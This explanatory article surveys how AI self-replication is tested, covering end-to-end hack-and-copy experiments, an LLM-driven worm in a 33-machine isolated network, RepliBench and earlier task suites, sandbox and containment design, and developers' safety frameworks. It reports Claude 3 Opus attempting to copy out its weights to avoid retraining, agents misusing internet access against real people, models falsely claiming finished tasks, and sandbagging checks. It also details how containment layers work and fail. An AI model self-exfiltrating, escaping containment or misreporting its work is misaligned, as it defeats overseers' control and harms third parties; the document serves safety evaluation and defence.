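# Testing whether AI systems can copy themselves: isolated test networks, elicitation effort and what the results show

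## What a self-replication test measures

A self-replication test measures whether an AI system can make a working copy of itself on another computer. The testers set up one or more target machines, give the system a goal and some tools, and record how far it gets. Government institutes, AI companies and independent research groups run these tests. They do so mainly because a system that could spread from machine to machine would be hard to switch off, since someone would have to find and disable every copy.

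A self-replication test evaluates an agent, which is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to act over many steps. The model consists of weights, the files of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model by loading them into memory on a computer with suitable processors and running an inference server, a program that takes in text and returns the model's answers. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. A replica is a copy of the model and its harness that runs on another machine and answers requests.

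All this makes an AI system harder to copy than a conventional computer virus, which can be small enough to attach to an email. One of the models used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights fill about 119 gigabytes. It runs on two H100s, data-centre processors that cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Two smaller Qwen models run on a single A100, an older chip, for $1 to $2 an hour. A target machine therefore needs the right processors and enough disk space before the agent starts. The agent then has to move the files, install the server software, start it and check that it responds. Each copy took between 30 and 60 minutes. Few machines on the public internet have such processors today, though Air and colleagues point out that capable models are shrinking while the number of suitable machines grows.

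### The parts of the task

Replication has four steps. The agent gains access to another machine, copies the weights and harness there, and gets the copy running. The copy then does the same to a further machine. Researchers call each move from one machine to the next a hop.

Tests differ in how much of the self-replication process they cover. Some researchers give the agent a login to the target machine, so the test begins with copying. Others use component tests, which score one skill at a time, as in the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*. In an end-to-end test, the agent has to complete every step of the defined task in one run, and testers log milestones to see how far an unsuccessful run got. Air and colleagues ran an end-to-end test in which the agent first had to break into the target. They counted a run as a success once the replica answered requests, and separately scored whether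 the replica then attacked another machine.

Other definitions are broader. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, "autonomous replication and adaptation" covers the ability to replicate, survive, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. The UK institute likewise includes getting and keeping money or computing power among the abilities that replication in the wild would require. An agent could pass Air and colleagues' test in every run and still fall far short of these definitions, because nobody tries to remove the copy and somebody else pays for the machine it runs on.

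An agent in a self-replication test may copy another model's weights rather than its own. The model whose weights it copies is called the payload model. Air and colleagues could not give agents based on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models their own weights to copy, because those models run on servers that outside testers cannot access, so they had the agents install Qwen's weights instead. When the payload model differs from the agent, the result measures how well the agent can break into a machine and set up a model there, but does not show whether the agent could obtain its own weights.

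### Capability and propensity

Capability is whether a system succeeds when it tries to copy itself, and propensity is whether it tries without anyone telling it to. Most published success rates measure capability, because the testers instruct the agent to replicate.

A system can have the capability to replicate itself without the propensity to do so, or the reverse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an example of the former. On 11 of the RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Over the same period, the institute found no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The tasks were simplified, however, and the institute thinks current models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

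Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, is close to the opposite case. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained the model on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition. But the experimenters had given it an easy opportunity. It did not have to break into a defended machine or get a copy running there, and the result does not suggest that it could have. The high rate also depended on a situation that the researchers had built to provoke the behaviour, which Air and colleagues say is typical of such findings.

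Published definitions sometimes mix capability with propensity. The UK institute describes self-replication as models making copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, which is propensity, but its success rates come from tasks it gives the models, which test capability. OpenAI's definition covers both, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". A percentage reported without explanation could therefore refer to either.

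### The two worries behind the tests

People may release a self-spreading agent on purpose. Worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves, are already common. An agent could also look for weaknesses in a system its makers had never seen, and change its approach when defenders respond. Air and colleagues expect both state-aligned groups and criminals to want such a tool. The model's own propensity to copy itself hardly matters here, since a person supplies the aim. A model's refusals also offer little protection if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, because the refusals can then be trained away. The Qwen models in the experiments are open-weight, and the harnesses around them are public too.

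The other worry is that an agent might spread on its own initiative. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described this "rogue replication" scenario, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Developers are training agents for longer and longer tasks, and an agent will generally do better at a long task if it keeps running and controls more resources. Such training might therefore produce an unintended tendency towards self-preservation. Air and colleagues find this argument persuasive enough to plan for the scenario, though they grant that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate.

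Unlike a criminal with a downloaded model, a rogue agent would also have to get its own weights off its developer's servers and then find hardware large enough to run them. Air and colleagues reply that it might copy a smaller model instead. It might, but that model would pursue the agent's aims only as far as the agent's instructions conveyed them, and it is not obvious that this is the same threat. For now, we can learn more from a capability test about deliberate release, where capability is the main thing missing, than about rogue agents, whose motive and access to the weights are also in doubt.

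### How one result can be a lower and an upper bound

Testers cannot let an agent practise on other people's computers, so they run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching anything outside. The target inside may be a single vulnerable server or a cyber range, a simulated network of machines built for practising or measuring attacks. The sandbox has to be unusually strong because the agent has been instructed to get past barriers. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that execute model-written code, and has added separate controls to keep riskier workloads off the internet.

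An agent's results in the sandbox depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. Testers can vary the prompts, the harness, the number of retries and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt. Poor elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. On a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the UK institute found that the best outside harnesses of late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent over a minimal one. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of this and found none,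 though it acknowledges that its method could miss some cases.

For these reasons, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Air and colleagues did not tune their harnesses and prompts to particular open-weight models or train any model for the task, so their success rates probably understate what the same models could do against the same targets with more preparation.

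But those targets were easy. Each had a single weakness and no defensive software, and each stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The prompt named the machine to attack, and that machine had the processors needed to run a copy. The rates almost certainly overstate how often the same agent would succeed against a defended company network.

An invented example may help to show how both can be true. Suppose an agent with an ordinary harness succeeds in 20 percent of runs against undefended machines. With better elicitation it would succeed in 50 percent of runs against those machines, and with the ordinary harness it would succeed in 2 percent of runs against defended ones. The measured 20 percent is then a lower bound on the agent's capability in the laboratory and an upper bound on its real-world success as it stands:

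| | Undefended laboratory machines | Defended real machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 20% (measured) | 2% |
| Better elicitation | 50% | somewhere from 2% to 50% |

The test does not fill the bottom right cell, which matters most for safety. The true figure could be above or below 20 percent, depending on whether better elicitation raises it more than real defences lower it.

The upper bound also holds only for one attempt on a typical defended machine. Some machines on the internet are badly defended, and an agent that could search for them would not be limited to the target it was given. Air and colleagues did not test that search, but they suspect that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with the right processors is the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

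### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will add when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Regulations in California, New York and the European Union build on these documents, although Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as voluntary.

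Replication was prominent in the early versions of AI companies' safety policies. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model with various precursors of autonomous replication would have counted as ASL-3, a level that requires stricter security and controls on use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) put a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction at the Critical level, the highest of four. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that still scored Critical after safeguards.

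Both companies have since moved away from this. In October 2024 Anthropic turned replication into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3 safeguards, and according to Air and colleagues it dropped the capability from the ASL-3 thresholds in version 3.0, in February 2026. A critic on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, found the 2024 change unsettling because Anthropic had not explained it. In April 2025 OpenAI put autonomous replication among its Research Categories, which cover risks that the company studies and develops tests for, but where no score blocks a release. OpenAI said it did this because its account of how the harm would come about was not yet mature enough.

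Later revisions have not restored the trigger. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, and the company's notes on the updates after 3.0 cover automated AI research, chemical and biological weapons, and outside review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for replication. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework. On September 1, it declared in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It still directed readers to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lists replication as a Research Category.

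Both companies still consider the risk. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic assessed "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of several routes to serious harm. OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication excludes cases that draw on capabilities the company tracks elsewhere. An agent that hacks its way onto a new machine is using cybersecurity skills, which OpenAI tracks and which can hold up a release, as they could have held up Astra's. Neither company any longer has a separate threshold for the remaining steps of copying the model, running it and repeating the process. Neither framework applies to Qwen, whose weights anyone can already download.

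## How the test networks are built and isolated

A test network must resemble a real one closely enough for the results to be informative, and it must contain the agent. Few ready-made networks do both. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Toronto, report in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that none existed for testing a worm driven by a language model, so they built their own with 33 simulated machines.

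### The parts of a test network

The agent begins on a starting machine, which usually holds whatever it has to copy. When Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the open-weight Qwen models, the model ran on the starting machine, next to its own weights and harness. When they tested the Claude and GPT models, the starting machine held the payload model's files, and the model running the agent stayed on the developer's servers. Guan and colleagues' worm starts as a single process on one machine. The model that controls the worm runs at first on computers outside the target network, which represent machines the worm took over earlier.

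Most tests of AI agents can keep the harness out of the agent's reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) designed its open-source testing software, Inspect, around this separation, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. An end-to-end replication test cannot separate the harness from the agent as cleanly, because the harness is part of what the agent has to copy. Air and colleagues ran the harness on the same machine as the open-weight model, and each copy of the Toronto worm runs on a machine that the worm controls. The worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attempt.

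The testers plant weaknesses in the target machines, so they know what the agent should find and can distinguish an agent that missed a weakness from one that found it but could not use it. Air and colleagues' targets each had one easy weakness, in a web application. For more variety, Guan and colleagues used machines running several versions of Linux, some of them many years old, and Windows Server editions from 2008 to 2022. These machines represent office workstations and small connected devices as well as servers. Some of their planted weaknesses are specific, published software flaws, and others are general mistakes, such as a default password that nobody changed. The researchers picked them from three public catalogues, including the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. They also added three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the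 model's training ended, to see whether the agent could use information missing from its training data.

A planted weakness guarantees a way in, which a real network does not. AISI's earlier cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a newer range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. Both models got through it. Zero Energy tests whether an agent can break in, not whether it can replicate, but anyone building a replication test would face the same design choice. Success is more impressive when nobody has planted a route, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers are less sure that a way through exists.

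In Air and colleagues' first set-up, a private network inside a single server connects the machines. Each machine has its own address, so they look like separate computers to the agent. The next target has the same name at every hop, which lets the researchers pass one unchanged prompt from copy to copy and means no copy has to choose which machine to attack. Guan and colleagues told their agent nothing about the network's layout or weaknesses, so it had to find the other machines and choose among them itself.

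To replicate in the wild, an AI agent might have to open an account with a cloud provider, pay for a server or prove its identity. These steps involve companies and people outside any network the testers own. In RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute used simulated versions of payment processors and cloud providers where it could. In one task, the agent has to sign up for an Amazon cloud account, and the testers simulate the email and text confirmations. In another, it has to get past a simple identity check with a fabricated photograph and document. In others, it tries to persuade simulated people to give it money. Running these tests on real services and people would involve fraud.

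Copying an AI model also takes a lot of ordinary software, which an agent would normally download. Guan and colleagues keep a store of approved packages on their own equipment. A program intercepts the agent's download requests and answers them from the store, so the internet appears to be available when it is not.

Processors are harder to provide. Guan and colleagues had 30 suitable ones for all their experiments and wanted to run several copies of the whole network at once. They therefore marked five of the 33 machines as having a processor that could run the model, but supplied the model's answers to every machine from a shared pool. When the worm took over one of those five, it launched more copies of its harness but did not install the model again, so the main experiments measure how the harness spreads. Guan and colleagues tested installing the model separately, on machines with real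 processors attached, where it worked in about 69 percent of 32 attempts. They argue that the shared pool does not inflate the number of machines the worm reached, but concede that it may have made the worm faster.

Finally, the testers need a record of what happened. The agent's own logs are not good enough if the agent can alter the program that writes them, as the Toronto worm could. Guan and colleagues used a central log to establish the order of events, then had separate programs inspect each machine directly for signs such as a running copy of the worm. They reported only what both sources agreed on. This precaution would be worthwhile even with an agent that never changed its own code, because models in RepliBench sometimes claimed to have finished a task when they had taken no action.

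### Containers and virtual machines

A machine in a test network is usually a container or a virtual machine rather than a separate physical computer. The two differ in how they use the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls which parts of the memory, disk and network each program may use.

A container is a group of programs that the kernel keeps apart from everything else on the computer. The programs have their own files, their own list of running processes and their own network address. All the containers on a computer share its kernel, so a new container does not have to start its own operating system, and testers can create and discard containers in large numbers. But the separation depends on the shared kernel, and a serious flaw in it would put every container at risk, along with the computer that runs them.

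A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs beneath the virtual machines and divides the physical processor, memory and network connection among them. An agent that takes complete control of a virtual machine, including its kernel, still has access only to simulated hardware. Virtual machines start more slowly and use more memory than containers because each one runs a whole operating system.

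The choice also affects what the testers can put on the network. A container shares the kernel of the computer it runs on, so a container on a Linux computer cannot be a Windows server. Some of the weaknesses that Guan and colleagues planted are in the Linux kernel. To plant one of those in a container, they would have had to leave the same flaw in the computer that was supposed to hold the agent in. With virtual machines, they could give each target its own kernel, however old or flawed.

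Testers can use AISI's toolkit to run a few containers with Docker Compose, or larger and changing groups of containers with Kubernetes. For high-risk tests, AISI provides a connection to Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. AISI has helped its American counterpart and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, to adopt these tools. *Sandboxing*, part of AISI's documentation for Inspect, covers separate files for each test case and whole networks of machines for cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Inspect Extensions* also lists Inspect Cyber, a package that makes such tests easier to build.

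The toolkit comes with a protocol for deciding how much isolation a test needs. It covers three things separately: which tools the agent may use, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the agent can reach over the network. Limiting tools can do little to isolate a replication test, because an agent that cannot run commands cannot copy anything. Isolation has to come from the sandbox and the network limits, and a strong sandbox does not make up for weak network limits, or the reverse. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity test in virtual machines with the internet connection deliberately left on. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, but some used the connection to act against real people and organisations.

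Air and colleagues used two set-ups. The first put the agent and its target in two containers on one server. After each successful copy, they saved the target's state and loaded it as the starting machine for the next hop. To confirm that a chain of copies did not depend on this container set-up, they also rented four virtual machines from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and used no containers. These machines were better separated from one another than the two containers, but they reached each other through public internet addresses, whereas the containers had a private network.

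| Set-up | Machines | What separates them | Services outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, first set-up | Two containers on one server | The shared kernel; a private network links the two | Agents could download weights from a public site |
| Air and colleagues, second set-up | Four rented virtual machines in four countries | Separate virtual machines with public addresses | The public internet links the machines |
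| Guan and colleagues | 33 virtual machines running Linux and Windows | Hypervisors and four layers of containment | Approved software from a local store |
| RepliBench (UK AI Security Institute) | Differ by task; some tasks use a network of machines | Sandboxes run through Inspect | Simulated payment, cloud, email and text-message services where possible |
| AISI, cybersecurity test of July 2026 | Two cyber ranges | Virtual machines, apart from AISI's other systems | Open internet, which AISI has since restricted |

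The table does not rank the networks because they had different purposes. Two containers are enough to test whether a model can complete the steps once. Researchers need a network closer to the Toronto one to study how a worm chooses among many different machines. They also need much stronger containment, because that worm can keep spreading for days without instructions.

### The Toronto group's four layers

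Guan and colleagues gave their agent the goal of gaining administrator rights on as many machines as possible. An administrator can change or switch off any software on a machine, including security software installed to restrain the agent. Any protection inside a virtual machine would therefore fail as soon as the agent succeeded at its task. The researchers concluded that enforcement "must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". In practice, this means the physical servers underneath the virtual machines and the services attached to those servers, where the agent never runs.

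The researchers built four layers of isolation. The first blocks all traffic leaving each virtual machine except what they have expressly allowed. This is safer than blocking a list of forbidden destinations, because the researchers do not have to guess where an agent might try to go.

The second layer is the software store, from which the agent can install what it needs. Without it, the researchers would have had to make an exception to the first layer by opening a real connection.

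As a third layer, the researchers blocked outgoing connections from the physical servers. The store and the service that looks up internet addresses handle the agent's requests but run outside the virtual machines, so the filter on the virtual machines would not be enough if either could contact the internet.

Guan and colleagues' fourth layer is a cryptographic check meant to prevent the worm from running outside the sandbox. It covers the case where someone accidentally starts the worm on an ordinary computer, which has none of the other layers.

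Rules like these can stop working without anyone noticing, for example after a server restarts with the wrong settings. One program therefore checks continuously that the rules are intact, and another restores them if they have changed.

The researchers also limited the worm itself by giving it no means of hiding or covering its tracks, and they held back improvements that would have made it stealthier without adding to the evidence. They plan to publish the test network but to give the worm's code only to researchers the university has vetted. Air and colleagues, by contrast, published their prompts and set-up scripts along with the rest of their infrastructure.

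Government advice has since moved towards the same rule. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, warns testers against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk. It recommends giving agents narrow permissions and login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. AISI reached a similar view after its July test, in which nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. AISI writes that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It now holds that good containment should not depend on a model respecting its limits.

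### The conflict between isolation and realism

When testers block a service, they make the test safer but also remove a route that a real attacker would have. An agent without an internet connection cannot attack a stranger's website, but it also cannot download an unfamiliar tool, read about a newly published security flaw, rent a server or deceive an employee by email. If the agent fails, the testers do not know whether an attacker using the same model would have failed too.

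In most of the successful runs in Air and colleagues' experiments, the agent copied the weights from the starting machine, as the researchers expected. In some, the agent found the same weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded them from there without anyone suggesting it. On a sealed network, the agent would have had to copy the weights from the starting machine or fail, and the researchers would not have learned that agents find this alternative.

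A store of approved software supplies only the packages that the researchers thought of, so an agent with a workable plan that needs a different package will still fail. Guan and colleagues found that their agent often made errors when it had to install software without a live connection. Some of those errors may have come from the weakness of a small model, but an agent on the open internet would more often have had an easier way to install the same software.

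An agent may also recognise that a service is simulated. Some models in RepliBench noticed that they were in a simulated environment and then refused to complete the task, while others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. A low score on such a task could mean that the model lacked the skill or that the simulation was unconvincing. The identity check was also simple, so an agent that learned to pass it could still fail at a real bank. Testers may therefore not know whether a model would do better or worse against the real service.

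AISI built its sandboxing toolkit partly because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some ran a model's code securely but did not let the agent use the internet or the file system, which ruled out many of the tasks AISI wanted to set. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI left internet access open so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

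After the July test, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs the tests, and could resume most of its work. Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation. All of the institute's evaluations outside cybersecurity already had fine-grained network controls, which permit some connections and block others.

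Such controls are a sensible compromise, but they should limit what an agent can do on a site as well as which sites it can reach. Agents can find useful tools on GitHub, where programmers publish and discuss code, but they can also contact people there. One of AISI's agents tried to get malicious code into a real project on the site, using invented identities to pressure the person in charge. A local copy that the agent can read but not write to, like the Toronto group's store, keeps most of the benefit with very little of the danger. Tests of whether an agent can deceive a person still need either simulated people, despite the doubts about them, or a closely watched live connection.

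The other way to keep a service open is live monitoring. If a monitor can stop an agent mid-run, testers can permit more than they otherwise could. In July, AISI's general security monitoring picked up the unusual traffic only after the fact, three days after the behaviour had begun. Monitoring during the run could have flagged or blocked it sooner. But the more often a monitor interrupts, the less the test resembles an uninterrupted attack, and testers have to decide how to score the runs they stopped.

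Some of the unrealistic features of these networks come from design choices rather than isolation. Guan and colleagues, like Air and colleagues, put no active defences on their targets, and every machine in the Toronto network has at least one weakness, whereas a real company would also have many well-protected machines. Testers could add defensive software and hardened machines to a sandbox without letting anything out of it. Zero Energy has stronger controls, which suggests that this is practical. Guan and colleagues left defences out because they wanted to study how the agent reasons about individual weaknesses, and they would have learned little about that if a virus scanner had stopped it at the first step. The choice suits their question but inflates the results, whereas missing outside services tend to make an agent look less able than it would be in the real world.

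An agent on the internet would have to search for suitable targets, and that search is harder to reproduce in a test network. Testers could build a large network in which only a few machines are both vulnerable and able to run a copy of the agent, but they would have to choose how many, and the measured rate of spread would depend heavily on that choice.

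## Tests of separate skills

In the first replication tests, researchers tested some of the skills that replication requires, one at a time, instead of asking an agent to replicate. The language models of 2023 would almost certainly have failed the whole task every time, and researchers could not have learned from those failures how far a model was from success or whether the next one had come closer.

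### METR's twelve tasks

METR, then the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, published an early set of these tests in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built three agents on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude to test how close these agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". The paper uses this term for a system that can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and notice when a plan is failing and change it. The definition does not require the agent to steal its weights from the developer, because the weights might already have leaked.

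The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to two that the researchers considered nearly as hard as replication. One was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to be the target, and the other was retraining an open model to handle longer texts. The tasks in between included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server and writing a script to restart the agent's harness after a reboot. For most tasks the researchers supplied the accounts that the agent needed, because agents often failed to create them and this weakness would otherwise have decided many of the results.

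Each agent tried each task once, for a total of 48 runs. A person marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete, using criteria written for that task. An agent that had to list the ten most-read BBC articles got partial credit for any correct title. In the phishing task, an unconvincing copy of the university's login page limited the run to partial credit even if every other step worked. Partial credit therefore covered very different amounts of progress, and adding up the partial marks would not show how close an agent was to replicating. Overseers intercepted emails to real people. They also intervened when a model refused, because they wanted to measure its ability rather than its willingness.

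The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they could not recover when something went wrong. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the target, and later got stuck signing up for web hosting. In the restart script task, another agent guessed wrongly where its harness was, then tried to stop the harness to test the script. The agent would have shut itself down if the harness on that machine had been real rather than simulated.

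Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate. They had chosen tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that could replicate should have passed most or all of them. They did not extend this conclusion to the next generation of models, which might be larger, have more training or use better harnesses. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed three more tasks than a pre-release version. This is weak evidence because each task was run only once, but it hints at how quickly results could change, even without training for replication.

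### Google DeepMind's ten tasks

Google ran similar tests on its first Gemini models. According to *Gemini* (2023), agents built on Pro and Ultra were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks, which involved acquiring resources and improving themselves. In 2024 Google DeepMind published ten "self-proliferation" tasks. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a version of these tasks for AISI's Inspect software, includes setting up an email account, installing a model, installing a web agent, operating a Bitcoin wallet and getting a celebrity's endorsement.

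Testers can score these tasks in three ways. In the end-to-end mode, the agent has to finish a single task, such as installing a model, without help. It doesn't have to carry out the whole replication process. In the milestone mode, testers divide the task into checkpoints and record which ones the agent can pass. In the "expert best-of-N" mode, the agent proposes several next actions, and a human expert picks the best one.

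Using all three gives a better idea of why an agent fails than METR's single middle mark. An agent that passes every milestone separately but never finishes the task has trouble combining the steps. One that finishes only when an expert chooses among its proposals can think of the right action but does not reliably choose it. This second agent may be closer to success than its score of zero suggests, since a modest improvement in judgment could make the expert unnecessary.

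Google has since reorganised its safety tests. Those for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) no longer had a separate heading for self-proliferation. They covered four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

### RepliBench

RepliBench, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April 2025, covers far more of the process. AISI designed it with a modified form of fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. The institute divided autonomous replication into four domains, then kept dividing until it reached skills small enough to test. This produced 86 tasks in 20 families, which are groups of related tasks that often differ in difficulty. (AISI's page for the paper shows 201 families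 because a footnote mark follows the number 20.) The paper has results for five models, though AISI's blog post mentions seven.

| Domain | Example task | What the models of early 2025 could do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check | Rented suitable servers and handled cryptocurrency well; persuaded some simulated people to send money; failed the identity check completely |
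| Replicating onto compute | Start a copy on another machine that can then do the same | Could write self-spreading programs, but struggled to set up a robust agent from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled to keep access for long periods |

Models did best where a task had a well-defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website, and worst where they had to build something that would keep working without them, which is much of what the last two domains require. For the identity check, agents produced crude identity cards, many of them drawn from scratch with simple graphics software. AISI expected scores to rise substantially because image generators had improved since the test. A model could therefore gain a missing skill by using someone else's product, without becoming better at planning or programming.

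AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. Pass@10 measures the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so it can be much higher than the success rate for a single attempt.

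### What a pass@k score means

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. Suppose it succeeds in any one attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect another. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that all k fail is (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

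An agent that succeeds in about 6.7 percent of its attempts, or roughly one in 15, has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which gives it a pass@10 score of 50 percent. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of failing all ten is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives 1 − p ≈ 0.933, so p ≈ 0.067.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@10 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
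| 5% | 40% |
| 6.7% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have passed the 50 percent mark on 15 families while failing about 14 of every 15 attempts in each. It probably did much better on some of them, but the count of 15 doesn't show whether an agent succeeds nearly every time or only occasionally.

The 6.7 percent is a minimum, because a family whose tasks vary in difficulty needs a higher average success rate to reach the same pass@10 score. Retries raise the score only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If a family has two tasks, and the agent always completes one and never completes the other, its average pass@10 score and its average success rate per attempt are both 50 percent. The required rate is also higher if the attempts are not independent, for instance because a fault in the test network spoils all ten.

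Gaps between an agent's best and average results are common outside self-replication tests too. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of astrophysics papers, gave seven models three attempts at each paper. For every model, the best attempts scored significantly higher than the average. In Google's tests of machine learning research, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human baseline on average, but in two cases its best result beat the best solution by a human expert.

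Whether pass@10 or the single-attempt rate is more informative depends on the consequences of failure. An agent installing software on a machine it controls can read the error message and try again, so allowing ten attempts is reasonable. But an agent that fails an identity check may have its account blocked, and one that fails to get past a company's security may alert the staff who run it. For those skills, the single-attempt rate is usually more informative. Pass@10 also counts a success even if the agent could not have told which of its ten attempts had worked, which an agent acting on its own would need to know before moving on.

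### The trend to 2025, and newer evidence

The UK AI Security Institute's later figures, which rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in summer 2025, are average success rates over ten runs of each task. Pass@10 instead counts a task as solved if at least one of ten runs succeeds. The summer 2025 score is therefore much more impressive than it looks beside Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass@10 score. An agent that succeeded in 60 percent of attempts on every task would have a pass@10 score above 99.9 percent, while a model that averaged 5 percent could have one as high as 40 percent. Plotting both measures on one graph could make progress look sudden or slow, depending on which measure came first.

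The averages cover only 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. AISI treats each task as one observation when it calculates the uncertainty. If success rates on 11 tasks had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, for example, the standard error of their average would be about 12 points. That is too much uncertainty to rank two models a few points apart, but far too little to explain a rise of more than 55 points, so the improvement on these tasks is real.

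However, an average score can rise while an essential skill stays weak. An agent that can pay for a server but cannot get a copy of itself running on it has not replicated. In AISI's most recent published breakdown, from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install themselves on a machine and keep access to it.

The models in that breakdown are more than a year old, and installation is no longer so clear a weakness. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models at Anthropic on the kinds of processors found in cheap household devices. One model, very small by current standards with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. The result does not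 update AISI's score, because the tasks are different, but it concerns one of the skills at which AISI's best models of 2025 were weakest.

### When failing at a part rules out the whole

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One kind, the inability argument, is that the system could not cause a certain harm even if it tried. AISI designed RepliBench partly to support such arguments, reasoning that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate. AISI adds an important caveat that this holds only if replication would happen the way it describes.

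For example, an agent that could not pass an identity check could not replicate if it had to rent its servers from a company that requires one. But Air and colleagues' agents took over their target machines by hacking, so they needed no account, money or identity card. A human accomplice could also pass the check for the agent. The agent may not need to steal weights either. RepliBench's stronger defences would stop many models from stealing them from a company's servers, but an agent that runs on an open-weight model could download its own.

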